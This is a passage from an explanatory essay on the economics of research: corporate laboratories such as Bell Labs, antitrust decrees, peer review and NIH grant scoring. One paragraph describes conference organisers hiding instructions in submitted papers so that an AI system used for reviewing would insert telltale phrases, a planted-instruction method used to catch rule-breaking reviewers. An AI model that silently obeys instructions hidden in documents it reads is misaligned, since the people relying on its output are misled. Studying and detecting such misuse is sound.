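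The gap mattered mainly to companies at the technological frontier with large market shares and little competition. General Electric had almost 90 percent of the lamp market in 1900 and could spread the cost of research over nearly every bulb sold in the country. Westinghouse, with 13 percent, did much less research. A 1911 antitrust settlement also required the two companies to share technical information on lamps, so Westinghouse could wait for General Electric's results.

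Companies that did more science also had more valuable patents and higher stock-market values relative to their assets. Arora and colleagues present these results as associations. Excellent managers or a strong monopoly might well have given a company both good patents and a famous laboratory. Companies with more published papers and prominent scientists tended to have more highly valuable patents, but the number of laboratory staff, taken alone, had no clear relation to the number of such patents.

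### What happened to invention

Hartog and colleagues matched patents granted between 1856 and 1945 with the inventors' census records and the National Research Council's lists. Until about 1920 the share of patents with more than one inventor was flat or slightly falling. It then rose quickly, and almost all of the rise came from companies, especially those with laboratories. In the nineteenth century co-inventors had often been relatives, and the laboratory gave unrelated specialists a way to work together. By the 1940s engineers were 0.7 percent of the workforce but produced a quarter of the patents.

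Hartog and colleagues counted a patent as novel if it was the first to combine a particular set of technology classes. On average, 5.4 percent of patents met this test. The rate was 3.3 percentage points higher for teams at companies with laboratories than for individuals who worked outside companies and were not engineers. Teams outside companies had no advantage over these individuals. This is some of the best evidence that laboratories raised α, because it compares individual patents rather than just counting researchers.

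The evidence has weaknesses. The data identify which patents belonged to a company with a laboratory, but not which came out of the laboratory itself. Companies probably founded laboratories in the fields with the best prospects, and allowing for six broad fields of technology reduces the advantage of teams by about a third. Women and foreign-born inventors took part much less in the new system than they had before. If better use of talent raises growth, as Jones suggests, their lower participation would have reduced it.

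Nicholas (2010), in *The Role of Independent Invention in U.S. Technological Development, 1880–1930*, found that independent inventors still accounted for more than half of American patents by 1930, over three times as many as companies with research laboratories. Companies kept buying outside inventions to complement their own research. In a sample of patents filed in 1928 and 1929, patents from 1975 to 2000 cited 36 percent of the independent inventors' patents, compared with 25 to 30 percent of those from companies with laboratories. By that measure the independents' patents were better on average, although the laboratories' patents more often combined technologies in new ways.

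### Bank failures and the move into companies

Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, asked whether the Great Depression helped to end the independents' lead. Some American counties lost many more banks than others in the early 1930s. They compared changes in patenting in badly hit counties with those in other counties of the same state. Patenting in the two groups had moved in parallel before the crisis.

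Patents by independent inventors fell 13 percent more in the harder-hit areas, and the gap lasted 70 years. The decline was largest among young and inexperienced inventors, and the lost patents tended to be of lower quality. Over the same years, large companies in the harder-hit areas increased their patenting relative to companies elsewhere, and much of the increase also came from young and inexperienced inventors.

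Banks rarely lent to inventors directly, so the bank failures probably indicate a wider loss of local money, such as the savings of wealthy neighbours who might have backed an invention. Babina and colleagues found similar results with other measures of financial disruption, but not with falls in retail sales or rises in unemployment. The decline was also larger for technologies used in industries that depend on outside finance. A company could pay for research out of its profits, which gave its laboratory an advantage unrelated to how well it organised science.

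Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that bank distress reduced the quantity and quality of invention by companies with research programmes, particularly in capital-intensive industries. The effect on the country as a whole was smaller because enough of these companies were in counties with healthier banks or in less capital-intensive industries.

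These results come from comparing places, so they cannot show whether the United States invented more or less because of the Depression. But they suggest that part of the laboratories' rise was a transfer of inventors. To that extent, the growth in laboratory staff overstates the growth in the country's research effort.

### Laboratories and productivity between the wars

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that the years after 1929 were the most technologically progressive of the twentieth century. He estimates that productivity in the private economy outside farming grew about 2.0 percent a year from 1919 to 1929 and 2.3 percent from 1929 to 1941. Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer later produced lower estimates and rejected the claim that the 1930s had the fastest growth of the century. By either set of estimates, productivity grew well during the worst depression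 in American history, while companies were hiring thousands of researchers.

Laboratories explain the timing of productivity growth less well within manufacturing, where nearly all of them were. Manufacturing productivity grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s, when factories were replacing steam-driven shafts with separate electric motors, but by only about 2.6 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, when laboratory employment was growing fastest. Much of the growth in the 1930s came from outside manufacturing. For example, new roads made trucking cheaper and helped railways and wholesalers to reorganise. The Depression also closed many of the least efficient plants, which raises average productivity without any invention.

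The growth equation gives a rough check. If laboratories had done all American research, total effort would have risen fivefold between 1927 and 1940. With λ at 1 and β at 3, growth in 1940 would then have been about twice its 1927 rate, even though technology was about a third more advanced. The growth rate in Field's estimates rose by only about a seventh. So either laboratories did a modest share of all inventive work at the time, or their results took longer than a decade to show up in output.

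Hartog and colleagues cite the suggestion that the rise and fall of corporate laboratories partly explain why American labour productivity grew faster between 1920 and 1970 and more slowly afterwards. Other possible causes of the faster growth in those 50 years include the spread of electricity, cars and high schools and, from the Second World War, large federal research contracts. Independent inventors also still held most patents in 1930, and products such as nylon reached the shops only at the end of that decade. *The Rise of American Ingenuity* (Nicholas 2017) reports a causal link between patented inventions and long-run growth in American states and counties from 1880 to 1940. Its data include independent inventors' patents, so the finding supports a general connection between invention and growth but does not isolate the effect of the laboratories.

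### Bell Labs and the 1956 decree

Bell Labs is the best-documented case because the US government twice took legal action against its owner, and economists have measured what happened to invention each time. In 1950 the laboratory employed 6,000 people, of whom about 2,000 were professional scientists and engineers, 1 percent of the US total. Its staff invented the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954, and one of them, Claude Shannon, published the theory of information in 1948.

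The Bell System filed about 1 percent of American patents each year between 1940 and 1970, and more than 70 percent of those came from its research arm, Bell Labs. Bell's scientists did not stand out by number of patents. Their reputation rests on a few enormously valuable discoveries, which count no more than any others in a patent total. A government investigation in 1934 found that Bell was using fewer than half of its patents, 4,225 of the 9,255 it owned or controlled.

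In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, accusing the company of shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. The Department of Defense lobbied to keep the company whole, and the case was settled by a consent decree in 1956. AT&T stayed intact but had to license all its existing patents free of charge and keep out of every business except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents in force, and more than half of them had their main use outside telecommunications.

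*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited the Bell patents. The comparison group, described in the version published in 2020, was closely matched patents from other owners. Citations to the Bell patents rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations, in the first five years. They rose by 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, old companies, which had presumably found it easier to negotiate licences before.

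In telecommunications equipment there was no increase. Bell's local telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other firms, so a rival with free access to the technology still had few customers. In other industries, where Bell did not operate, the same patents helped new firms start. The transistor is the most important example. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the antitrust suit and Bell's liberal licensing with getting the independent semiconductor industry started.

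Estimates of this kind vary widely with the patents involved. Studies of other cases in which patent protection ended found effects on follow-on work ranging from none, for genes, to a 50 percent increase, for patents that courts had struck down. The last figure may be high because only patents worth fighting over reach court.

In fields with newly opened Bell patents, the number of patents rose by 25 percent over five years, compared with similar fields, and kept rising. Watzinger and colleagues read this as evidence that antitrust policy can affect the long-run rate of technological change. The increase would also fit a long-lasting effect on the level of productivity rather than its growth rate, because patents per year can stay higher while each one adds less. The study does not measure productivity.

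### The break-up of 1984

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and in January 1982 the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became independent in 1984. They were then free to buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

Many people feared that the breakup would harm Bell Labs, which monopoly profits had funded. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. The two groups had grown in parallel from 1970 until the settlement. Between 1982 and 1990, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in the Bell technologies than the comparison predicts, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. The increase was about 1,065 patents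 a year, or 2.6 percent of the American total. Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent, so the increase in patents probably reflected more than a change in patenting habits.

For Bell itself, Watzinger and Schnitzer built an artificial comparison company from IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted so that its patent numbers matched Bell's up to 1981. Bell's successors filed 24 percent fewer patents than this comparison, but about 16 more a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations, an increase of more than a third. Watzinger and Schnitzer suggest that the old monopoly had little reason to replace its own products. For example, Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if the calls could be recorded.

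The results suggest that a great laboratory inside a monopoly can hold back its industry even while it makes important discoveries. But the data stop in 1990, and a laboratory can keep producing for years with ideas and staff from before a break-up. AT&T spun off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent in 1996, and the laboratory shrank a great deal afterwards. Scientists did Nobel-winning work there in the 1980s, but nobody knows what a Bell Labs with secure funding would have found in the 1990s. Patents close to commercial use are also easier to count than basic research that becomes useful decades later.

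### Companies publish less science

In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi followed more than 4,000 publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2006 and counted scientific papers with at least one author on a company's staff. In a typical industry, the number of papers per company fell by about 20 percent a decade. Part of the fall came from new companies that published little, but companies that had been publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, by about 25 percent a decade. The drop was about 32 percent a decade in the most influential journals and close to zero in the least influential.

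Patents rose over the same period. IBM's scientists published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents increased from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006. In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn a quarter to a half of their credit from patents. Some of the fall in papers may therefore reflect companies asking scientists for patents instead of papers, rather than less research. But this would not explain why basic and applied research also fell, from 28 percent of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to 21 percent in 2009.

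Arora and colleagues used stock prices and takeover prices to study why companies were doing less science. The stock-market value associated with a company's past papers fell, and so did the price buyers paid in takeovers for companies that published research. The value associated with patents held steady. If research had only become more expensive, the scientific knowledge a company already had would have been harder to replace, and investors should have valued it more. Arora and colleagues conclude that companies were gaining less from doing their own science.

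The inference depends on investors judging long-term research correctly. If they had become more impatient, as some critics of the stock market believe, the price of scientific knowledge would have fallen even if that knowledge was still as useful. Arora and colleagues found no sign that inventions had come to rely less on science or to draw on older science. They conclude that research had lost value to the companies but probably not to society.

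### Universities do research, companies develop it

Universities now tend to do most of the basic research, while small firms turn promising results into inventions and large companies buy, develop and sell them. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 encouraged American universities to patent discoveries made with federal money. Companies with more than 10,000 employees accounted for 73 percent of non-federally funded research and development in 1985 and 51 percent in 2008. In a survey covering 2007 to 2009, 49 percent of innovating companies said their most important new product had come from outside.

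Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* that this arrangement has slowed the use of new science. University research is seldom in a form that a company can readily turn into a product, and start-ups and university patent offices cannot fully replace laboratories that brought many disciplines together on one large problem. Repairing the Audion, for example, took 25 researchers two years, and AT&T had a telephone network in which to use the result.

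On the opposite view, if companies took up science because American universities were weak, they had less reason to continue once federal money had made those universities the best in the world. Large companies were also often poor at using their own discoveries. Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto built the first computer with a graphical screen, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from it. A start-up with a single product has a stronger incentive to sell it. Fort and colleagues found a rise in patents per research dollar, which is at least consistent with specialization having worked.

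Productivity data do not settle the question, but they give little support to the claim that the decline of corporate laboratories did large harm. American productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, before the measured fall in company papers began. It recovered for about ten years from the mid-1990s, while IBM was publishing less every year. Lags could explain both facts, since cuts to basic research in the 1980s might not have affected growth until after 2005, when it slowed again. But an explanation that allows lags of any length is hard to test, and no study compares productivity in industries that lost their laboratories with productivity in similar industries that kept them.

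### AI companies as research laboratories

Companies have never stopped doing research. In 2020 they spent nearly $90 billion on basic and applied research in the United States, almost half of the national total. The clearest sign of a return to the older model of corporate science is in AI. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

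Current conditions resemble those of the 1920s. Training a large AI model takes equipment that few universities can afford, and a few companies with very large markets can spread the cost. Alphabet, the owner of Google, spent about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, or about 0.17 percent of US national output, compared with 0.025 percent for AT&T in 1930. Most of Alphabet's money went to developing products, so the figure overstates its spending on science, but AT&T's budget also included development.

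Some of the work has clearly been science. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and two scientists at Google's DeepMind laboratory shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies still build the strongest models in 2026, and how fast they progress is a separate subject from how they organise research.

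It is unclear whether AI companies will keep publishing their research. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as one reason. Counts of papers may therefore miss much of what these companies discover. Such counts would have been just as misleading for Du Pont, whose laboratory had more than 3,000 staff and published 21 papers between 1926 and 1940.

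## Peer review of papers

Scientists who want others to rely on a result usually submit it to a journal or, in computer science, to a conference. An editor then asks specialists in the same field, known as referees or reviewers, whether to publish the manuscript and what its authors should change. Funders use a similar procedure to choose among grant applications.

Peer review could speed up invention by catching errors before other researchers build on them, pointing readers to the best work, or improving manuscripts. Each of these would raise α in the growth equation. But reviewing also takes up researchers' time and delays publication.

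### How refereeing became the rule

Fyfe (2016), in *The pre-history of peer review*, studied the history of the *Philosophical Transactions* and found that its refereeing developed in the nineteenth century as a practice of the Royal Society. It was also convenient for editors, who could blame the referees when they turned down a member's odd paper. Historians used to date refereeing to 1665, when the journal first appeared.

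Other learned societies did the same, but commercial journals generally did not until well into the twentieth century, as the historian Melinda Baldwin explains in *Papers, please*, published by The Naked Scientists. Refereeing became normal across journals only after the Second World War, according to *Editors, Referees and Committees* (Fyfe, 2020). Baldwin's *In Referees We Trust?* found that many journals deliberately went without it and that scientists did not consider those journals less reliable. The belief that sound science must be peer-reviewed dates from the Cold War.

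Much of modern science developed without referees. Einstein's 1905 papers on relativity went to a journal whose editors judged submissions themselves, and *Nature* published the structure of DNA in 1953 without sending the paper to referees. But science was much smaller then, and an editor could know most of the people in a field. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions in 2026, almost four times as many as in 2023.

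### Catching errors

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major errors of method in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomization, meaning that chance did not really decide which patients got the treatment, but fewer than 40 percent of the reviewers who did not reject a paper reported it.

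Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. If each had a 29 percent chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers together would find 64 percent of the errors, or almost six of the nine. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same things.

Some of the *BMJ* reviewers took a workshop or a self-teaching course between papers, which made little difference. A meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled four randomized trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on review quality, although results varied widely between trials. Detection rates have also been low outside medicine. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw.

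### Choosing the best papers

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports figures from 166 papers in 2014 and 882 in 2021.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
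| Expected disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In both 2014 and 2021, about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee. The committees did better than chance, but only by about a third. They agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. Many of the other disagreements concerned borderline papers, and counting near misses as agreement reduces the 2021 disagreement rate to 16 percent. Submissions grew more than fivefold from 2014 to 2021, but decisions did not become noticeably less consistent.

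Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who organised the first experiment, estimate in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that about half of the variation in scores reflects a judgement that reviewers share and half reflects the individual reviewer's opinion, after allowing for some reviewers being more generous than others. They also point out that consistent decisions need not be correct, since two committees that only counted references would always agree.

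To test whether the decisions were correct, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had no detectable relation to citations. Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores predicted more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any relation harder to detect.

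Medical journals show a similar pattern. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading journals in 2003 and 2004. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and low reviewer scores also predicted fewer citations. Yet the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without consulting reviewers.

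The journals accepted only about 6 percent of the manuscripts, so random selection would have had about a two in five chance of missing all 14 exceptional papers. The result suggests that the journals had little ability to recognise such papers, but not that they were biased against them.

The strongest evidence that referees can judge quality comes from economics. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna compared referees' recommendations on about 30,000 submissions to four leading journals with the papers' later citations. Clancy reports in *What does peer review know?* that the recommendations predicted which papers would be among the most cited 2 percent. Publication in a prestigious journal itself attracts citations, but that cannot explain the whole relation, because more favorable recommendations predicted more citations even among rejected papers. Card and DellaVigna also found that papers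 by authors with long publication records received more citations than the recommendations implied. Referees may hold established authors to a higher standard, or readers may cite them more often for work of the same quality.

### Improving manuscripts

In a 2007 Cochrane review, a systematic survey of medical evidence, Tom Jefferson and colleagues looked for tests of whether journal peer review improves biomedical papers. They found only 28 suitable studies, most of which compared one way of reviewing with another, such as hiding or revealing names. Two studies suggested that review and editing made papers more readable and better reported, but Jefferson's group doubted that the finding would hold at other journals. They stressed that the lack of evidence did not mean peer review was ineffective.

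Later trials have found small gains. Between 2005 and 2010 the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* randomly assigned some manuscripts an extra reviewer who specialised in research methods, or a check against reporting guidelines. According to *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations*, these steps slightly improved how completely the papers described their research. The evaluators were not supposed to know which papers had received the extra review, but they guessed correctly for 62 percent of them, so their expectations may have influenced the ratings.

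Feedback outside formal review also has a small effect. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) chose a random half of about 31,000 papers posted online and emailed AI-generated comments to their authors. These authors posted 12.55 percent more revisions in the next month than authors who received no email, but this amounted to only one extra revision for every 200 papers. A reminder without comments might have had part of this effect.

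### Accepting a study before its results exist

Reviewers normally see a study after it is finished, when the results can influence their opinion. In a registered report, they judge the question and the planned method before the study is done. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The neuroscientist Chris Chambers introduced the format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013.

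Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

If 44 of 100 studies had positive results, journals would have to publish all 44 and only 2 of the 56 negative ones for positive results to make up 96 percent of what appears in print. Some of the missing negative results were probably never submitted, and researchers may have turned others into positive ones by trying several analyses. Other teams may unknowingly repeat the unpublished failures.

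Psychologists chose which studies to register, and they may have chosen those with doubtful hypotheses. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often because someone suspected that the original result was wrong. But only about half of the reports that tested new ideas had positive results, so replications explain little of the gap. As in the heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied, a stricter procedure produced fewer apparent discoveries, and this may well have been an improvement.

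### AI feedback and AI-written reviews

Conferences have begun to test AI on reviewing, partly because submissions are growing quickly. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial before the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, in which half of about 45,000 reviews were randomly selected for private comments from an AI system. The system asked reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, for example, or pointed them to a passage that answered their question. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. Two researchers, who were not told which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, although the pairs came from reviewers who had followed most of the suggestions. The papers' acceptance rate was 32.3 percent,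 not significantly different from 30.8 percent in the control group. The feedback made some reviews clearer, but the trial did not measure whether it led to better decisions.

The AAAI conference went further and gave every paper in full review for its 2026 meeting one labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under $1 each. Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews made more errors of their own and dwelt too much on minor points. Only 13.8 percent of committee members said that an AI review had changed their evaluation. Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from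 AI, so their ratings are weaker evidence than a test with planted errors would be.

Many reviewers now use AI whether or not the rules allow it. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues banned AI for the reviewers of randomly chosen papers and compared these with papers whose reviewers could use AI to understand the paper and polish their text. Acceptance rates were almost the same, at 26.5 percent with AI allowed and 27.0 percent under the ban. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway. Detection software, which makes mistakes, classified as human-written only 48 percent of reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, and 35 percent from those randomly allowed to use AI. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a rule that many reviewers broke, and the results might have been different if no reviewers under the ban had used AI.

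The organisers also hid instructions in the papers that made an AI system add two telltale phrases to its output. This caught 398 reviewers who had papers of their own under review, and the conference rejected 497 submissions as a penalty. The survey suggests that these cases were a small fraction of the violations.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an industry estimate that about 21 percent of ICLR's 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI. AI also helps to write a growing share of the papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs to test whether AI-assisted reviews favor AI-assisted papers. It found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, which were more often AI-assisted, and that this mostly explained the apparent favoritism.

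Widespread use of the same few models could also weaken the benefit of having several reviewers. Three reviewers catch many more errors than one when they miss different ones, but reviewers who rely on the same model will tend to miss the same errors.

### Benefits, costs and the missing growth estimate

The experiments start with existing manuscripts, so they miss any earlier effects of review. Authors who expect referees may check their work more carefully or abandon a weak paper before submitting it. Review also certifies papers for readers who cannot judge them, such as a doctor reading about an unfamiliar drug. The Royal Society's *Refereeing the evolution of trust in editorial practices* (2020) argues that refereeing, despite its flaws, made the wider editorial system more trustworthy. Certification is less reliable because so many decisions depend on the choice of reviewers, but the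 evidence from rejected papers suggests that acceptance still carries some information.

Reviewing a paper takes less time than many people assume. Reviewers in a *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on each manuscript. At that rate, the 45,000 reviews for ICLR 2025 would have taken about 45 working years, spread over thousands of people. In 2008 the Research Information Network, a British policy group, valued reviewers' time worldwide at £1.9 billion a year, roughly 0.3 percent of world spending on research and development.

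Delay probably does more harm. Conferences take three or four months to decide, and journals often take longer, especially if an author has to try several. If review delayed the use of every new result by a year, and technology grew by 1.5 percent a year, the technology in use would be at most 1.5 percent less advanced than without the delay, and its long-run growth rate would be the same. Authors in many fields now post papers online before review, which makes the loss smaller. With β at 3, review would offset a year's delay if it permanently raised α by about 5 percent. But if referees tend to reject unconventional work, review could also reduce recharge, and that loss might be much larger.

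Nobody has estimated whether peer review raises α by 5 percent, by more, or at all. Its effect is hard to isolate because journals adopted it gradually during the same decades in which public research budgets, universities and the number of scientists grew greatly, and by the end of the twentieth century few comparable journals lacked it. Citations, the usual outcome measure, partly reflect where a paper appeared. If review makes authors work more carefully, journals without referees would benefit too, because authors often write a paper before they know where it will be published.

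To get better data, historians could find out when several hundred journals adopted refereeing, and economists could then compare how often later patents cited papers from early and late adopters in the same field. A journal could also publish a random half of its acceptable submissions at once and send the other half through review first. Researchers would then repeat a sample of studies from both groups and track which results other scientists and companies used. This would measure how review affects the reliability and use of results, but not whether authors work differently when they know referees will read their papers. To measure that, a journal would have to tell authors before they began a study whether anyone would review it.

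## Competitive review of grant applications

Funders have to choose among projects before anyone knows how they will turn out. Most public funders ask a panel of specialists to score written applications, then pay for the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. This can speed up discovery in two ways. The money lets people do research they otherwise could not, which raises S in the growth equation, and good scoring sends the money to more productive projects, which raises α.

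The best-documented system is at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. One to three panel members first read each application and score it for the importance of the question, the approach, the originality, the skill of the applicant and the research environment. The panel drops the weaker 40 to 50 percent without discussion. It debates the rest, and every member then scores them in private. The NIH converts the average scores to percentiles, with 0 as the best, and each institute funds applications roughly in that order. In 2013 only 14 percent of applications were funded.

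### How well scores predict results

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared the scores of 137,215 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. They left out rejected applications because unfunded projects will produce less whatever their merit. A score 10 percentile points worse, about one standard deviation, was associated with 7 percent fewer papers, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents.

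These figures compare grants that the same panel scored in the same year, and adjust for the applicants' publications, past grants, experience and universities. Without the adjustment for past publications, the citation gap was about 20 percent. So a little over a fifth of the panels' apparent skill came from recognizing strong track records, and the rest came from something in the proposals that the records did not show.

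The panels were best at spotting exceptional work. Grants scored 10 points worse produced 22 percent fewer papers that ranked among the most cited 0.1 percent of their year. But the scores did not help identify grants whose papers hardly anyone would cite. NIH officials had made exceptions to fund the roughly 1 percent of grants with scores worse than 50. These grants did better than expected from their scores, so the officials may have seen merit that the panels missed.

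Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the 102,740 of these grants that had scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Scores explained only about 1 percent of the variation in citations among them. Grants with scores of 2 or better stood out, but those with neighbouring scores from 3 to 20 were hard to tell apart. Seventeen percent of the grants with a perfect score of 0 produced no citations. If the NIH had funded only half of the group, chosen by score, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58 percent chance of selection, compared with 50 percent in a lottery.

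Both findings can be right, partly because the NIH had already rejected most of the weak applications. The remaining grants have similar scores, so the scores can explain little of the difference in their results. If scores and results both followed bell curves, scores that explained 3.5 percent of the variation in results among all applicants would explain less than 1 percent among the top-scoring fifth.

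Fang and colleagues also asked how well a score predicts the success of a single grant, while Li and Agha asked how much the average result changes with the score. Citations vary widely between grants, with an average of 291 and a median of 116 across Li and Agha's full sample. A score can therefore be almost useless for predicting the result of one grant and still be valuable to an agency that awards thousands. In Fang and colleagues' data, grants with a percentile score of 5 received on average almost 100 more citations than grants with a score of 15.

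Some of that gap is probably spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH became more selective, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year. But both samples contain only funded grants, so they cannot show how often panels reject the best ideas.

### Disagreement between reviewers

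In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues imitated the NIH procedure and had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality or about how many strengths or weaknesses should correspond to a given score. All 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, so this sample also lacked weak applications.

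Discussion led reviewers on the same panel to agree more, but different panels still reached different conclusions about the same applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a 2017 presentation by Carnes and Pier, gives agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Reviewers working alone scored 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within a panel but −0.05 between panels that had discussed the same applications.

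Reviewers agree much more about weak applications than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a weaker application deserved funding 81 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 33 to 35 percent for the top-scoring ones. Greater expertise made no difference to how often they agreed.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, found moderate agreement among reviewers in 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Average reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, was 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3.1 percent of the disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers, so removing the harshest or most erratic ones would do little to reduce it.

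Adding reviewers does help. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average score of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Earlier studies put *r* between 0.17 and 0.37. To reach 0.75, which researchers usually regard as good, a funder would need 15 reviewers per application if *r* is 0.17 and 6 if it is 0.37.

Some funders report closer agreement among reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers for a European Union fellowship programme agreed closely even before discussing the proposals. This may be partly because most proposals scored highly, which left little room to differ.

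### What the money adds

Funded applicants usually publish more than rejected ones, but they might have done so without the grant. Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line largely avoids this problem.

The funding line is not strict, though. From 2003 to 2007, 13 percent of the NIH's standard grants went to applications that scored below it. Economists allow for this by dividing the gap in output at the line by the gap in the chance of funding. Suppose applicants just above the line have an 80 percent chance of a grant and those just below have a 20 percent chance. If those above the line publish 0.6 more papers on average, the estimated effect of a grant is 0.6 ÷ (0.8 − 0.2), or one paper.

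Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) applied this method to NIH applications from 1980 to 2000 and also estimated a gain of about one paper. A grant worth about $1.7 million increased publications over the next five years by that amount, or 7 percent. The gain was probably small because many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. The estimate therefore measures the advantage of an NIH grant over the applicant's next-best source, and it greatly understates how much research would be lost if all the money disappeared.

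Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, compared whole areas of research to capture effects on companies. NIH panels cover scientific subjects, but most of the institutes that pay for the grants cover diseases and have separate budgets. One of two equally good applications can therefore be funded and the other rejected because one institute has more money that year, so some areas of research receive more than others partly by luck. Azoulay and his co-authors estimated that an extra $10 million for an area led to 3.1 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two grants of the size that Jacob and Lefgren studied.

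Companies often build on public research without any formal connection to it. SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, reports on a study of 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. Of these grants, 8.4 percent led directly to a patent, but 30.8 percent produced research that private patents cited. A citation does not prove that the company needed the research, so the estimate based on lucky funding is better evidence of cause.

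### Funding people, states and wartime laboratories

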